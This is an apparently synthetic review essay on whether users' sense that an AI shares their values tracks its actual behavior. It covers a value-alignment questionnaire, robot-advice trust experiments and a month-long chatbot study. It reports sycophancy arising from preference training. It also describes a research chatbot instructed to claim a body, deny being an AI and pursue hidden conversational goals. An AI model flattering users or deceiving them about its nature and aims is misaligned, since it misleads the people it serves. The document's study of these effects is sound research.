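# Do users' judgments that an AI shares their values match how it behaves?

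## What it would mean for a judgment of shared values to be accurate

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that runs on a large language model and answers questions, drafts text and increasingly carries out tasks for its user. People who use one regularly tend to form a view of its values, including whether it cares about, or at least acts on, what they think is important. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, call this perceived value alignment. By this they mean how closely someone who has used a system and watched what it does thinks its values, goals and preferences match their own. This perception can be right or wrong, and it is not obvious how to tell which.

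In a case from the same paper, a university teacher has a digital assistant answer the mail while the teacher is away. A student asks for more time on a thesis after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal that cites the rules. But the teacher would have granted this request, because the emergency was grave enough to outweigh the rule. A week earlier, after watching the assistant handle a run of ordinary requests, the teacher might have told a colleague, "It shares my values." What would have made that remark true?

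Part of the difficulty is that research on AI alignment often leaves "values" undefined. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely, were often shallow and were missing from some papers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

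Hegemann and colleagues, drawing on McKinlay's group and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, distinguish values, goals and preferences. Values are aims that hold across situations, and people rank them differently. A goal is what someone pursues in a particular task, in the service of some value. A preference ranks the options at hand. One often cannot infer the value from the goal, and this is what went wrong with the thesis. The teacher's earlier refusals fit a person who always puts consistency first and, equally well, one who does so only until the hardship reaches a certain point. So people can easily agree on a list of values, since nearly everyone approves of both fairness and compassion, and the informative cases are those in which the two conflict.

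We can assess whether a judgment of shared values is accurate without deciding whether a program can really value anything. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) set that question aside in *AI and My Values* and study what people can observe. The same approach is possible here because an assistant's choices favor some considerations over others, and we can compare that ordering with the user's.

### Four things the user might be judging

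The teacher could have meant several things, one of which is the values that the model states. If asked whether rules should yield to hardship, the model will probably give a sensible answer. Such answers are weak evidence, because a model's stated positions may not predict what it chooses in a concrete case.

An AI also seems to have values in conversation, which show in the considerations it raises, what it praises, and whose side it takes when the teacher complains about a student. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research on chatbots in actual use, which found that the values a model expresses vary with the task and partly mirror the user's own. A teacher who talks a lot about fairness will hear a lot about fairness. The values expressed in the conversation do match, but the AI may only be reflecting the teacher's.

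Behavior that the user can see is better evidence. If the assistant drafts replies and the teacher reads each one before it goes out, the teacher sees the assistant's actual choices and can reject the bad ones. Most people still use assistants in roughly this way, giving them one task at a time and looking at every result.

Conduct out of the user's sight is what the assistant does when nobody checks, such as the mail it sends while the teacher is away or the options it discards without mentioning them. The remark to the colleague matters most as a claim about this conduct, because people hand over tasks so that they don't have to watch them. Yet all the teacher's evidence came from statements, conversation and visible conduct. The user is inferring what they will not see from what they have seen, and the judgment is accurate if the unseen conduct also follows the user's ranking of values.

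### Sharing, understanding, trusting and liking

A person can understand someone's values without sharing them, as a good swindler does. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a conversational agent is aware of a user's values but does not serve the user's welfare. Conversely, an assistant that granted every request for an extension would have decided the thesis case correctly without understanding why. Hegemann and colleagues therefore divide perceived alignment into *value understanding*, which concerns whether the AI grasps what matters to the user, and *value manifestation*, which concerns whether its actions and results reflect it.

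Trust is also distinct from a judgment of shared values, since a user can rely on an assistant to do a task competently while it pursues an outcome the user would not endorse. Still, the two judgments tend to go together. In the study by Hegemann and colleagues, trust correlated with perceived understanding at r = .60 and with perceived manifestation at r = .64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. These correlations are high, but some people may still trust a system without thinking it is aligned with them.

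The more general the questions, the more strongly people's answers correlate. Rahman and colleagues had 150 people talk through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and then rate the model on seven measures: the quality of its responses, whether it had behaved rightly, whether they would use it again, its likeability, its intelligence, and two kinds of trust. The average correlation among the seven was .78, so people seem to have based all their ratings on a single favorable or unfavorable impression.

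Although users' ratings of an assistant's different good qualities are correlated, users don't grant all of those qualities equally readily. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of these, 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice, but only 43% agreed that it understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. On a separate scale, 47% trusted its information and advice completely or quite a lot. These differences are compatible with the correlation, because an enthusiast may rate every quality higher than a skeptic does while both find good advice easier to believe in than care. This complicates the question of shared values, because most studies measure trust, liking or satisfaction, and their results apply to perceived alignment only to the extent that the user's general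 impression drives both.

### When a judgment tracks behavior

Research on trust in AI already has terms for describing how accurate a user's judgment is. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of this research, describes a model by Schlicker and Langer that separates a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a user perceives. The user's assessment is accurate to the degree that the two agree. Since nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, users rely on cues, and accuracy depends on whether those cues are related to trustworthiness and on how people use them. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) gives interface design as an example of a poor cue, since it has little to do with how reliable a system is but can strongly influence how reliable it seems. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses the term "calibrated trust" for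 trust that matches the system.

The scheme also applies to values, though a weaker standard than a full match is useful. Judgments *track* behavior if they differ when the behavior differs, and so help to predict it. Users who all rate every assistant two points too high are badly calibrated, but their ratings may still track behavior perfectly. "Behavior" here means what a model does in tests or logs, scored without using the user's impression of it, because otherwise the impression would be compared with itself.

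Researchers can test whether ratings track behavior by showing people two systems that behave differently and seeing whether the ratings differ. They often report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of individual scores. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Hegemann and colleagues used this kind of test to check their questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. A gap shows that people responded to something, but systems that behave differently often differ in manner too, so an experimenter has to keep manner the same to attribute the gap to behavior.

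With a larger number of systems, one can compute the correlation between users' ratings and measured behavior. But two users may give the same assistant opposite ratings for shared values and both be right, because they rank their values differently. Ratings of speed or factual accuracy would not have this complication. The unit to score is therefore a user paired with an assistant, and averaging over all users loses some of the relevant information.

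The most demanding test is whether a judgment formed in one situation predicts the AI's behavior in another. The teacher's judgment might have passed both easier tests: it could have distinguished this assistant from a careless one, and matched behavior across many assistants and routine requests. But it failed on the first request of a kind the teacher had not yet seen the assistant handle. Anyone deciding what to delegate needs judgments that pass this test, which is also the hardest to study because it requires measuring both the user's impression in the old situation and the AI's behavior in the new one.

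The user's own values, against which the AI's are compared, can also change. Rahman and colleagues had 150 people discuss dilemmas with a model and 50 others read a fixed AI-written text on the same dilemmas. After talking with a model for up to ten minutes, people ranked personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations higher than the readers did, although the models were instructed not to advocate any values or recommend anything. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. The seven ratings did not reliably predict whose values had shifted. A researcher who asks about a user's values right after a conversation may therefore be partly measuring the conversation's effect.

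### How much a yes is worth

Users can recognize most of the assistants that share their values, and yet their saying so can provide almost no information. Suppose 100 assistants act on their user's values and 100 do not, and users say "it shares my values" of 80 in the first group and 75 in the second. Users are then right about 80 of the 155 assistants they say this of, or about 52%, compared with the 50% of all 200 assistants that act on their user's values.

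If users instead say yes to 80 of the first hundred and only 20 of the second, 80 of the 100 yeses are correct, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. In general, a yes multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two approval rates, which is 80/75, or about 1.07, in the first case and 80/20, or 4, in the second. Working out how informative a yes is therefore requires knowing both how often users approve of assistants that act on their values and how often they approve of assistants that don't.

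A high rate of correct yeses can also mislead when most assistants act on their users' values. Suppose that 90% do, and that users still say yes to 80% of those assistants and 75% of the others. About 91% of the yeses are then correct, but a person who said yes to every assistant would be right 90% of the time. The rate is high because most of the assistants are good, and it would fall if fewer were.

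A company that collects ratings from thousands of people can detect a gap of five percentage points between two assistants more easily than a single user can. But the gap is evidence about how the assistants behave only if differences in their behavior caused it.

### Actual and perceived similarity between people

Psychologists who study attraction have faced a version of this problem. They can measure how similar two people are by comparing their attitudes or traits, and they can separately ask one of them how similar the two seem. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field studies. Overall, attraction correlated at .47 with actual similarity and at .39 with perceived similarity, so actual similarity might seem to matter more.

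The breakdown by type of study reverses that impression. Actual similarity predicted attraction when two people had not interacted or had interacted only briefly, though the effect was weaker after any interaction. In existing relationships it had no significant effect. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings. Among people who know each other, then, liking is associated with believing that the other person is similar, whether or not that belief is correct.

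This precedent is not proof, because Montoya and colleagues were studying what predicts attraction, and their correlations do not measure how accurate the perceptions of similarity were. Liking someone may lead people to believe that they are similar. Established partners may also be so similar already that their remaining differences explain little about their attraction. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that long acquaintance and a strong sense of common ground are signs of actual common ground, and a user who has talked to an assistant every day for a year has both.

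### How ratings enter training

The accuracy of these judgments matters beyond the individual user because developers use closely related judgments to build the assistants. Developers first train a language model to predict how a text continues, which does not by itself make it helpful or safe. Then, in *preference training*, people compare pairs of responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. (In a common variant, they adjust the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model.) The choice between two responses is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what matters. Smart and colleagues object that relying on this proxy risks reducing complex, culturally situated values to binary choices. Hegemann and colleagues point out that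 in current training nobody asks users whether the system understood what they cared about or acted on it.

A choice of this kind is closer to attraction than to a judgment of similarity. If raters even slightly prefer responses that agree with them or flatter them, training will pick up that preference too. Researchers call such responses *sycophancy* when the situation called for correction. Suppose that acting on users' values raises approval by five points and a pleasing manner raises it by twenty. An assistant trained to win approval then has four times as much to gain from the pleasing manner.

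## When users can see the conduct: a questionnaire and a robot teammate

People have the best chance of judging a system's values when they can watch what it does. Researchers have studied this case with a questionnaire that people filled in after watching a car or a travel agent at work, and with a robot whose priorities the experimenters could set.

### Building the questionnaire

Until October 2026, researchers had no tested questionnaire for perceived value alignment, so they wrote their own questions and could not tell whether two studies had measured the same thing. To build the Perceived Value Alignment Scale, Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 items (statements that a respondent agrees or disagrees with) from questionnaires on related subjects such as teamwork and shared understanding. They reworded the items to fit any system and deleted repetitive items, irrelevant items and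 items tied to one kind of task, which left 274. Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or scale design then rated the relevance of each item, and 106 remained.

About 600 people then each watched or read one of six scenarios and rated all 106 items. The scenarios included a household robot, a photo editor and a medical robot that enforced health goals against its user's will. Hegemann and colleagues used factor analysis to find groups of items that people answered in similar ways. They kept 15 items that clearly belonged to one of two groups, then dropped two after testing the grouping on 259 new people, leaving 13.

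Eight of these measure value understanding, including "can put itself in my shoes" and "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure value manifestation, and all are complaints, such as "led me away from what I wanted". People answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An answer of x to a complaint counts as 6 − x, so that higher scores are always more favorable. The understanding score (VU) and the manifestation score (VM) are the averages of their items, and the overall score is

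PVAS = (VU + VM) / 2

Suppose a user's answers average 2.5 on the understanding items and 2 on the complaints. VU is then 2.5, VM is 4, and the overall score is 3.25. A plain average of all 13 items would be 3.08, because more of the items are about understanding. Scores are only useful for comparing systems or versions of a system, since nobody has established what a typical score is.

### A risky turn and the wrong London

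To check that scores respond to behavior, Hegemann and colleagues showed 658 people one of four scenarios. Two were videos, filmed from inside an autonomous car, of a left turn across traffic. In one the car waited for oncoming traffic to stop, and in the other it made a risky maneuver. The remaining two were chats in which a travel agent planned a budget trip to London. One agent planned for London in England. The other planned for London, Ontario, and also ignored the user's wish to travel cheaply. The differences between the better and worse versions, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), were:

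| Comparison | Value manifestation | Value understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful car and risky car | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Right London and wrong London | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen viewer of the careful car gives a higher manifestation score than a randomly chosen viewer of the risky car about 72% of the time. For understanding, the figure is 57%, not much above the 50% expected by chance. On a six-item short form of the scale, understanding scores did not differ significantly between the two cars.

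So judgments differed when behavior differed. The car videos are especially good evidence because the cars didn't talk, so a pleasant manner could not have influenced viewers. But the behavior that differed may have had little to do with values. The travel agent confused two cities, a mistake that someone who shared all the user's values could also make. Ignoring the budget is closer to a conflict over what matters, but the same agent committed both faults, so we cannot tell how much each lowered the scores. The careful car gave up time for safety, which is a choice between values. But nearly every passenger wants to avoid a crash, and viewers may simply have thought the risky car drove badly.

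The items allow this reading, since "The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task" is true of almost any failure, whether it comes from incompetence or from different priorities. Among the aspects of trust that Hegemann and colleagues measured, manifestation correlated most strongly with belief in the system's reliability and competence (r = .67). The scores correlate at about .6 with overall trust, so trust and perceived alignment share a little over a third of their variation, but these correlations don't show how much of the rest concerns values.

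Hegemann and colleagues also did not measure what the participants valued. A sharper test would use two competent travel agents, one that pays more to save time and one that accepts a longer journey to save money, and show both to people with each preference. The two groups should favor different agents if the scale measures shared values, and the same agent if it measures general quality.

Participants also had to imagine that the trip or the ride was their own. The month-long chatbot study by Yun and colleagues avoids that problem because its participants had talked to the AI they judged.

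### Compliments and complaints

Understanding and manifestation also may not be two separate perceptions. All the understanding items are favorable to the system and all the manifestation items are unfavorable, and people often answer favorable and unfavorable statements differently even when both concern the same thing. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, gave each of 1,266 students one of four versions of a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. The original version mixes statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" with statements in the opposite direction, and a single factor did not fit the answers well. When they reworded the statements to all point the same way, a single factor fit reasonably well. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* describes a similar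 split in a questionnaire about mathematics.

In the alignment scale, the understanding items are worded favorably and the manifestation items are worded as complaints, so either wording or subject could have produced the two groups. The 15-item version had one favorable manifestation item, about whether the user can influence the system's decisions. Hegemann and colleagues removed it because it fit poorly with the complaints in the second sample, but the poor fit may have been due to its subject rather than its wording. Two standard criteria had suggested six or eight factors, and the researchers chose two after inspecting a plot. The best evidence for a real distinction is that the risky turn lowered manifestation scores much more than understanding scores. This is not decisive, because people who dislike what they see may be readier to endorse a complaint than to withhold a compliment.

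This matters for anyone who uses the two scores separately. Some people tend to agree with any statement. A person who answers 5 to everything gets 5 for understanding, 1 for manifestation and 3 overall. The bias cancels out in the overall score, but the separate scores look like those of a user who feels understood and rejects what the system does. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting both scores partly so that researchers can detect such users. Rewriting half the items in each group would show whether the items still divide by subject. It would be sensible to do this before training models on the scale, as the same paper proposes.

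### A robot that adopts its partner's priorities

Two years earlier, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, had run an experiment that avoids some of these problems, because it set a robot's priorities to match those of each person. In their task, a soldier searches a series of buildings for gunmen, and a robot advises the soldier either to go straight in or to send an armored vehicle first. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to deploy. The person playing the soldier makes the decision. Both the person and the robot have a reward function of the form

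reward = −(w_health × health lost + w_time × time lost)

where the two weights add up to 1. The closer their weights, the more closely their values agree, at least for this task.

Bhat and colleagues began with simulated people. A simulated person's trust rises if the action the robot recommended turns out at least as well, by the person's own weights, as the alternative would have, and falls otherwise. The more the person trusts the robot, the more likely they are to follow its next recommendation.

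When 70% of the buildings held a threat, pairs with mismatched weights ended with much lower trust than matched pairs. The mismatch mattered less when only 30% did. When there is little danger, going straight in usually suits both a person who gives more weight to health and a robot that gives more weight to time, so their disagreement stays hidden. Much the same was true of the teacher's assistant until the request for a thesis extension arrived.

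Bhat and colleagues also simulated a robot that infers a person's weights from their choices and adopts them, and compared it with a robot that always weighted health and time equally. The adaptive robot kept trust high whatever the person's weights were. In the simulation, using the vehicle always loses 10 points of time, while going in unprotected loses 10 points of health only if there is a gunman. With equal weights, going straight in therefore has the lower expected loss unless a gunman is certain to be there. Advice to go straight in suited people who cared more about time, and for them adaptation made no clear difference. People who cared more about health lost trust in the fixed robot.

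But trust generally ended up very low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their values matched. To see why, suppose that both give health a weight of 0.95 and time a weight of 0.05, and that a scan puts the chance of a gunman at 10%. Going straight in then has an expected loss of 0.95 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.95, while sending the vehicle has a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The robot chooses by expected loss, so it correctly recommends the vehicle. Nine times out of ten, however, the building is empty, and the person, judging by the actual result, concludes that the robot wasted time.

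This result depends on how Bhat and colleagues programmed the simulated people, and real people may give a sensible precaution more credit. But it shows how someone can watch a well-aligned system closely and still misjudge it, because a small number of outcomes reflects luck as well as the system's values.

### The study with people

Bhat and colleagues then had 24 students carry out three missions of 40 sites each, with threats at 23 of the sites. A different version of the robot advised them on each mission, and they didn't know which one they had. The non-learner assumed the student shared its own fixed weights. The non-adaptive learner inferred the student's weights but used them only to predict the student's reactions. The adaptive learner inferred the weights and based its recommendations on them. Students reported their trust on a slider after every site.

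On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.65 for the adaptive learner, 0.45 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.42 for the non-learner. Students followed the adaptive learner's advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. The most useful comparison is between the two learners, because both estimated the student's weights but only the adaptive one acted on them. So real people, like the simulated ones, trusted a robot more when it acted on their priorities.

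Students also thought they performed better with the adaptive learner. Their performance, scored using the weights they had stated before the mission, did not differ significantly among the three robots. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a real improvement, but the students' impression is not good evidence of one.

Bhat and colleagues found that students made much the same decisions whichever robot advised them, and suggest that trust rose because the adaptive learner agreed with those decisions more often. The study did not ask students whether the robot shared their values. Students may have trusted it more because they noticed that it did, or just because they liked getting advice that matched what they already planned to do. These explanations are hard to separate here because the robot could agree consistently only by learning the student's priorities, whereas a chatbot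 can agree with someone without learning theirs.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a companion paper by the same four researchers, adds an experiment with 30 other students. This time learning started from a good estimate of students' values, based on earlier participants. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three robots, so adaptation made little difference. We would expect this if trust depends on how closely the robot's priorities match the student's, since there was little mismatch left to correct. Students said they would rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments made it less predictable.

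### When similarity leads to trust

People could see the robot's values in its advice at 40 sites. Other experiments have described an AI's values to people or conveyed them in a single message, so we can learn more from them about the effects of believing that an AI is similar than about whether that belief is correct. In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) showed people charts comparing their own values with those of two imaginary advisers. People strongly preferred advice from the one whose values matched theirs. On questions of value, this preference was weaker for AI advisers than for human ones, and Li and Xu warn that people may be less vigilant about an AI's values than about a person's.

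In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) had 89 people rank ten values and then receive advice on a hostage rescue from five agents. Each agent's advice promoted a different pair of the participant's values, from the top two to the bottom two. Trust correlated with perceived similarity at .46. But perceived similarity did not follow the researchers' design, because participants rated the agent that promoted their third- and fourth-ranked values as more similar to them than the one that promoted their top two. One short message may have been too little to judge by.

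*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on allocating kidneys. People who disagreed with an AI were more likely to change their decision if its recommendations reflected values like their own, whether or not they perceived the AI as similar. An AI's values can therefore influence people through its conduct even if they don't judge those values accurately.

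Similarity does not always increase trust, either. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* (Chen, Zu and Song, 2023) studied 200 people. Pairing people who favored the greatest total good with autonomous cars that followed strict moral duties had a more positive effect on trust in the cars than matched values did. People may want a car to follow principles that they would not apply themselves.

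None of these experiments tested whether people could predict what a system would do in a new kind of situation. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) tested this for autonomous driving by showing people examples of behavior chosen to reveal a car's objectives. Some ways of choosing the examples were better than others at helping people anticipate the car's behavior in unfamiliar situations. The researchers chose the examples using a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see, and concluded that such models still needed work. Ordinary users see whatever behavior their own requests happen to bring up, rather than examples chosen to be revealing.

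## A month of conversation: being convinced that an AI understands one's values

Most people get to know an assistant by talking to it, and they tell it about themselves as they do. To study what people conclude from such conversations, Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat with a bot called Day for about a month in the summer of 2025. They then showed each person a picture of their values that an AI had drawn from the chats and asked how good it was. Afterwards, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values. Yet when the AI filled in a questionnaire on a participant's behalf, it gave the participant's own answer only 30% of the time.

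### Three hours with Day

Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to be "the best friend the user has ever had", to claim that it had a body and never to admit to being an AI. On average, participants sent it 159 messages over 24 days and chatted for 3.3 hours in total, about the length of one long evening. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), a companion study of the same chats, reports that the researchers had asked participants to write as though they were in a coffee shop where anyone could overhear, so they may also have been guarded.

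On the other hand, Day probed into personal matters more than most assistants do. Before each session, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier chats and wrote Day a profile of the participant and some goals for the conversation. For part of the study, it was instructed to look for the person's "core motivations, fears, values". Gemini models also produced the picture of each participant's values, so participants were not judging the model they had talked to.

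Participants filled in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, and their answers served as the standard of comparison. The questionnaire has 57 statements, three for each of 19 values. Each statement describes an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her to be wealthy", and respondents rate how much they resemble that person from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The values fall into four families, described in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*: openness to change, self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature), self-enhancement (success and power) and conservation (safety, rules and tradition).

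Some people rate everything highly, so the score for a value is the average of a person's three answers about it minus their average over all 57 answers. Someone who averages 5 on wealth and 4.5 overall scores 0.5 for wealth, while someone who averages 4 on wealth and 3 overall scores 1, because they rate wealth higher relative to their other values.

### Recognizing oneself

Each participant then spent about an hour and a half examining how the AI had interpreted them. They began with a map of the topics they had discussed, about 110 per person, arranged around six areas of life such as work and leisure. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map represented their values accurately. One said it was striking to see herself "from not inside of my head".

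This is weak evidence that the map was accurate, because nobody saw a wrong map for comparison. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. In that study, 18 regular ChatGPT users rated 215 conclusions that a model had drawn about them from their own chats, and they judged 77% to be accurate. They rejected some, including one that mistook a detail in a pasted job advertisement for a fact about the user. But the only check on accuracy was the users' own opinion, and people are inclined to accept descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect when the description is vague enough to fit almost anyone. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that people considered made-up AI predictions about themselves more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive.

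The next test did include wrong pictures. Participants rated four unlabeled answers to each of five questions, on the questionnaire's six-point scale. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about whether community or individual freedom matters more. The other three were questions that the participant would ask a possible friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" An AI wrote all four answers, working from different material. The average ratings were:

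| What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random questionnaire scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On the personal questions, people rated answers in their own persona more than 2.5 points above answers in the opposite one. Over half of that gap is between the random answers and the opposite ones, so it comes more from people rejecting views they dislike than from recognizing their own. The random answers did fairly well. Some participants said they gave them middling marks because the answers were nice or general enough to suit anybody, which sounds like the Barnum effect.

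The ratings also mixed tone with position. Yun and colleagues asked for a single "like me" rating because people in their pilot tests had judged both at once. In one published example, the opposite persona's answer about community is stiff and formal ("I would posit that..."), while the other three are chatty. A participant could have rejected the formal answer for its tone alone.

A better comparison is between the two sets of answers written from questionnaire scores. The AI had no access to how the participant talked in either case, and the main difference was whether the scores were real or random. People preferred the answers based on their real scores by 0.9 to 1.3 points, or roughly 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. This is the study's best evidence that people's judgments track values as well as style. The preference is about as large as the effect of the wrong London on the alignment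 scale, and here the difference was definitely one of values.

### How often the AI was right

For the last test, Gemini answered all 57 questionnaire items as though it were the participant, using only the chats. Its answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If both had answered at random, with all six answers equally likely, 17% of the answers would have matched exactly and 44% would have been within one point, so Gemini did better than chance.

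But doing better than random answers is easy, because one can often guess what people value without knowing anything about them. On independence of thought, for example, the AI was within one point on 75% of the items, one of its better results, but its weighted kappa was only 0.01. Weighted kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The AI's answers were usually close, but they were almost no help in identifying which participants valued independence more than others. Averaged over the 19 values, kappa was about 0.25. The highest scores were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement.

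Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of about .58 between the AI's picture of participants' values and the participants' own, at the level of whole values. Part of such a correlation can come from the AI knowing that most people care more about their friends than about power. As a rough benchmark, *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (2014) found that people's ratings of the values of someone they know well typically correlated above .65 with that person's own ratings. That figure is corrected for measurement error, which raises it, so the two are not strictly comparable. Personality seems to be hard to read from text too. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the personality traits that language models inferred from people's writing correlated at about .25 to .40 with self-reports.

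The AI tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. It also tended to treat silence about a topic as indifference and to read too much into small details. One doctoral student rated being wealthy at 5, but the AI had put it at 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab.

The questionnaire probably caused some of the disagreement. Participants' answers to the three items on independence of thought were barely consistent with one another, so no one could have predicted them well. One woman realized that she had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* notes that although researchers have validated Schwartz's theory in over 80 countries, results from Chinese samples have been inconsistent. Even an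 AI that understood participants' values perfectly would therefore not have matched every answer, and its answers might sometimes have been more accurate than the participants' own.

Participants then compared two charts, one based on their own answers and one on the AI's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 chose their own as the better picture. If they had chosen at random, 15 or more would have done so only about 2% of the time, so most could tell that the AI's version was worse. The five who preferred the AI's chart had sent Day slightly fewer messages than the others (an average of 154, against 161). This difference proves little with so few people, but it gives no sign that they preferred the AI's chart because the AI knew them better.

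### Explanations that change people's minds

Participants had mostly judged well up to this point. They then learned which chart was which and could read the AI's reasons for each of its 57 answers. The reasons were written in the first person, as if the participant were speaking.

One item says that it is important to the person that their country is secure and stable. A doctoral student in educational technology had answered 5. The AI had answered 2 for him, explaining that he didn't really think about this. Its only basis was that the subject had never come up, and he had sent Day 70 messages, the fewest of anyone. But after reading the explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

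A history graduate heading for law school read an explanation of the same item. The AI had inferred from his strategy games and his reading about AI risk that he cared about national stability, and had given it a 5, as he had. He was impressed by how precise it was. Both readers were persuaded, although his explanation supported his answer and the other contradicted its reader's, so being persuaded was no guide to whether the AI had good evidence.

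People are sometimes right to change their minds after reading an explanation. The woman who had misread some questions learned something true, and the doctoral student may have too, since people do flatter themselves in questionnaires. But in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) describe participants who immediately revised their view of themselves, several of whom noticed themselves doing it, and count this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

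Other participants were not persuaded. The AI was 95% confident that a business analyst wanted above all to avoid being shamed, because she had said she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist". It gave her a 6, but she kept her own rating of 3, saying that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. A man who worked in machine learning rejected the suggestion that he wanted power over people, though he had enjoyed provoking Day to see how it would react. These participants had a definite reason to disagree, whereas the doctoral student was judging a claim about something he seldom considered. Explanations may be most persuasive when people understand their own values least, which is also when they are least able to check whether the explanations are right.

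Experiments on other kinds of decisions have found that explanations can persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among those new to AI who received a written explanation, 76.7% switched when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% switched when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second, as for the value of a yes, shows that a switch multiplies the odds that the AI was right by only about 1.05. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions relied on them more when the predictions were right than when they were wrong,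 so they could already tell good predictions from bad to some extent.

This makes it hard to interpret the 13 participants who agreed that AI can understand human values. They answered that question after reading the explanations, and some of them may have believed it before the study began. The study also had no control group that read equally fluent explanations of somebody else's profile. If just as many people in such a group had been convinced, accuracy would explain little of the conviction. Yun and colleagues also did not test whether the participants whose values the AI inferred most accurately were the most convinced, as one would expect if conviction tracked accuracy. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study since 2025, so the AI's accuracy and the appeal of its explanations may both have changed.

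### Understanding values and having them

While 65% of participants agreed that AI can understand human values, only 35% agreed that it can have them. Yun, Taranova and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which measures warmth without feeling it. So at least some people can believe that an AI understands what they care about without believing that it cares about the same things. Seventeen of the 20 participants also worried about companies building profiles of people's values. The ChatGPT users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues were less comfortable with third parties using conclusions about them than with the AI company doing so. On a five-point scale, their comfort averaged 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on those conclusions.

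The study tested only whether an AI could describe people's values. Day never had to make a decision for anyone, so the study has no behavior to compare with either belief.

Day did have hidden goals, however, and the companion study asked people about its behavior. Depending on the date, its instructions were either to keep probing a single subject or to get bored and change the subject. Of the 22 people in that study, 19 of whom were also in the study of values, 11 said that Day had its own agenda. They were right, but nobody talked to a version of Day without hidden goals, so we can't tell whether those 11 had noticed something in Day's behavior or would have said the same of any chatbot that posed as a friend.

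## One model with four personas: test scores against user ratings

The month with Day produced many user judgments but no measurements of behavior to compare them with. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both. They wrote instructions that varied how sycophantic OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was and ran each version through a series of tests. Then they had people talk to the same versions and rate them. This is the closest available test of whether users' ratings follow measured behavior, although the ratings concern respect, trust and satisfaction rather than shared values.

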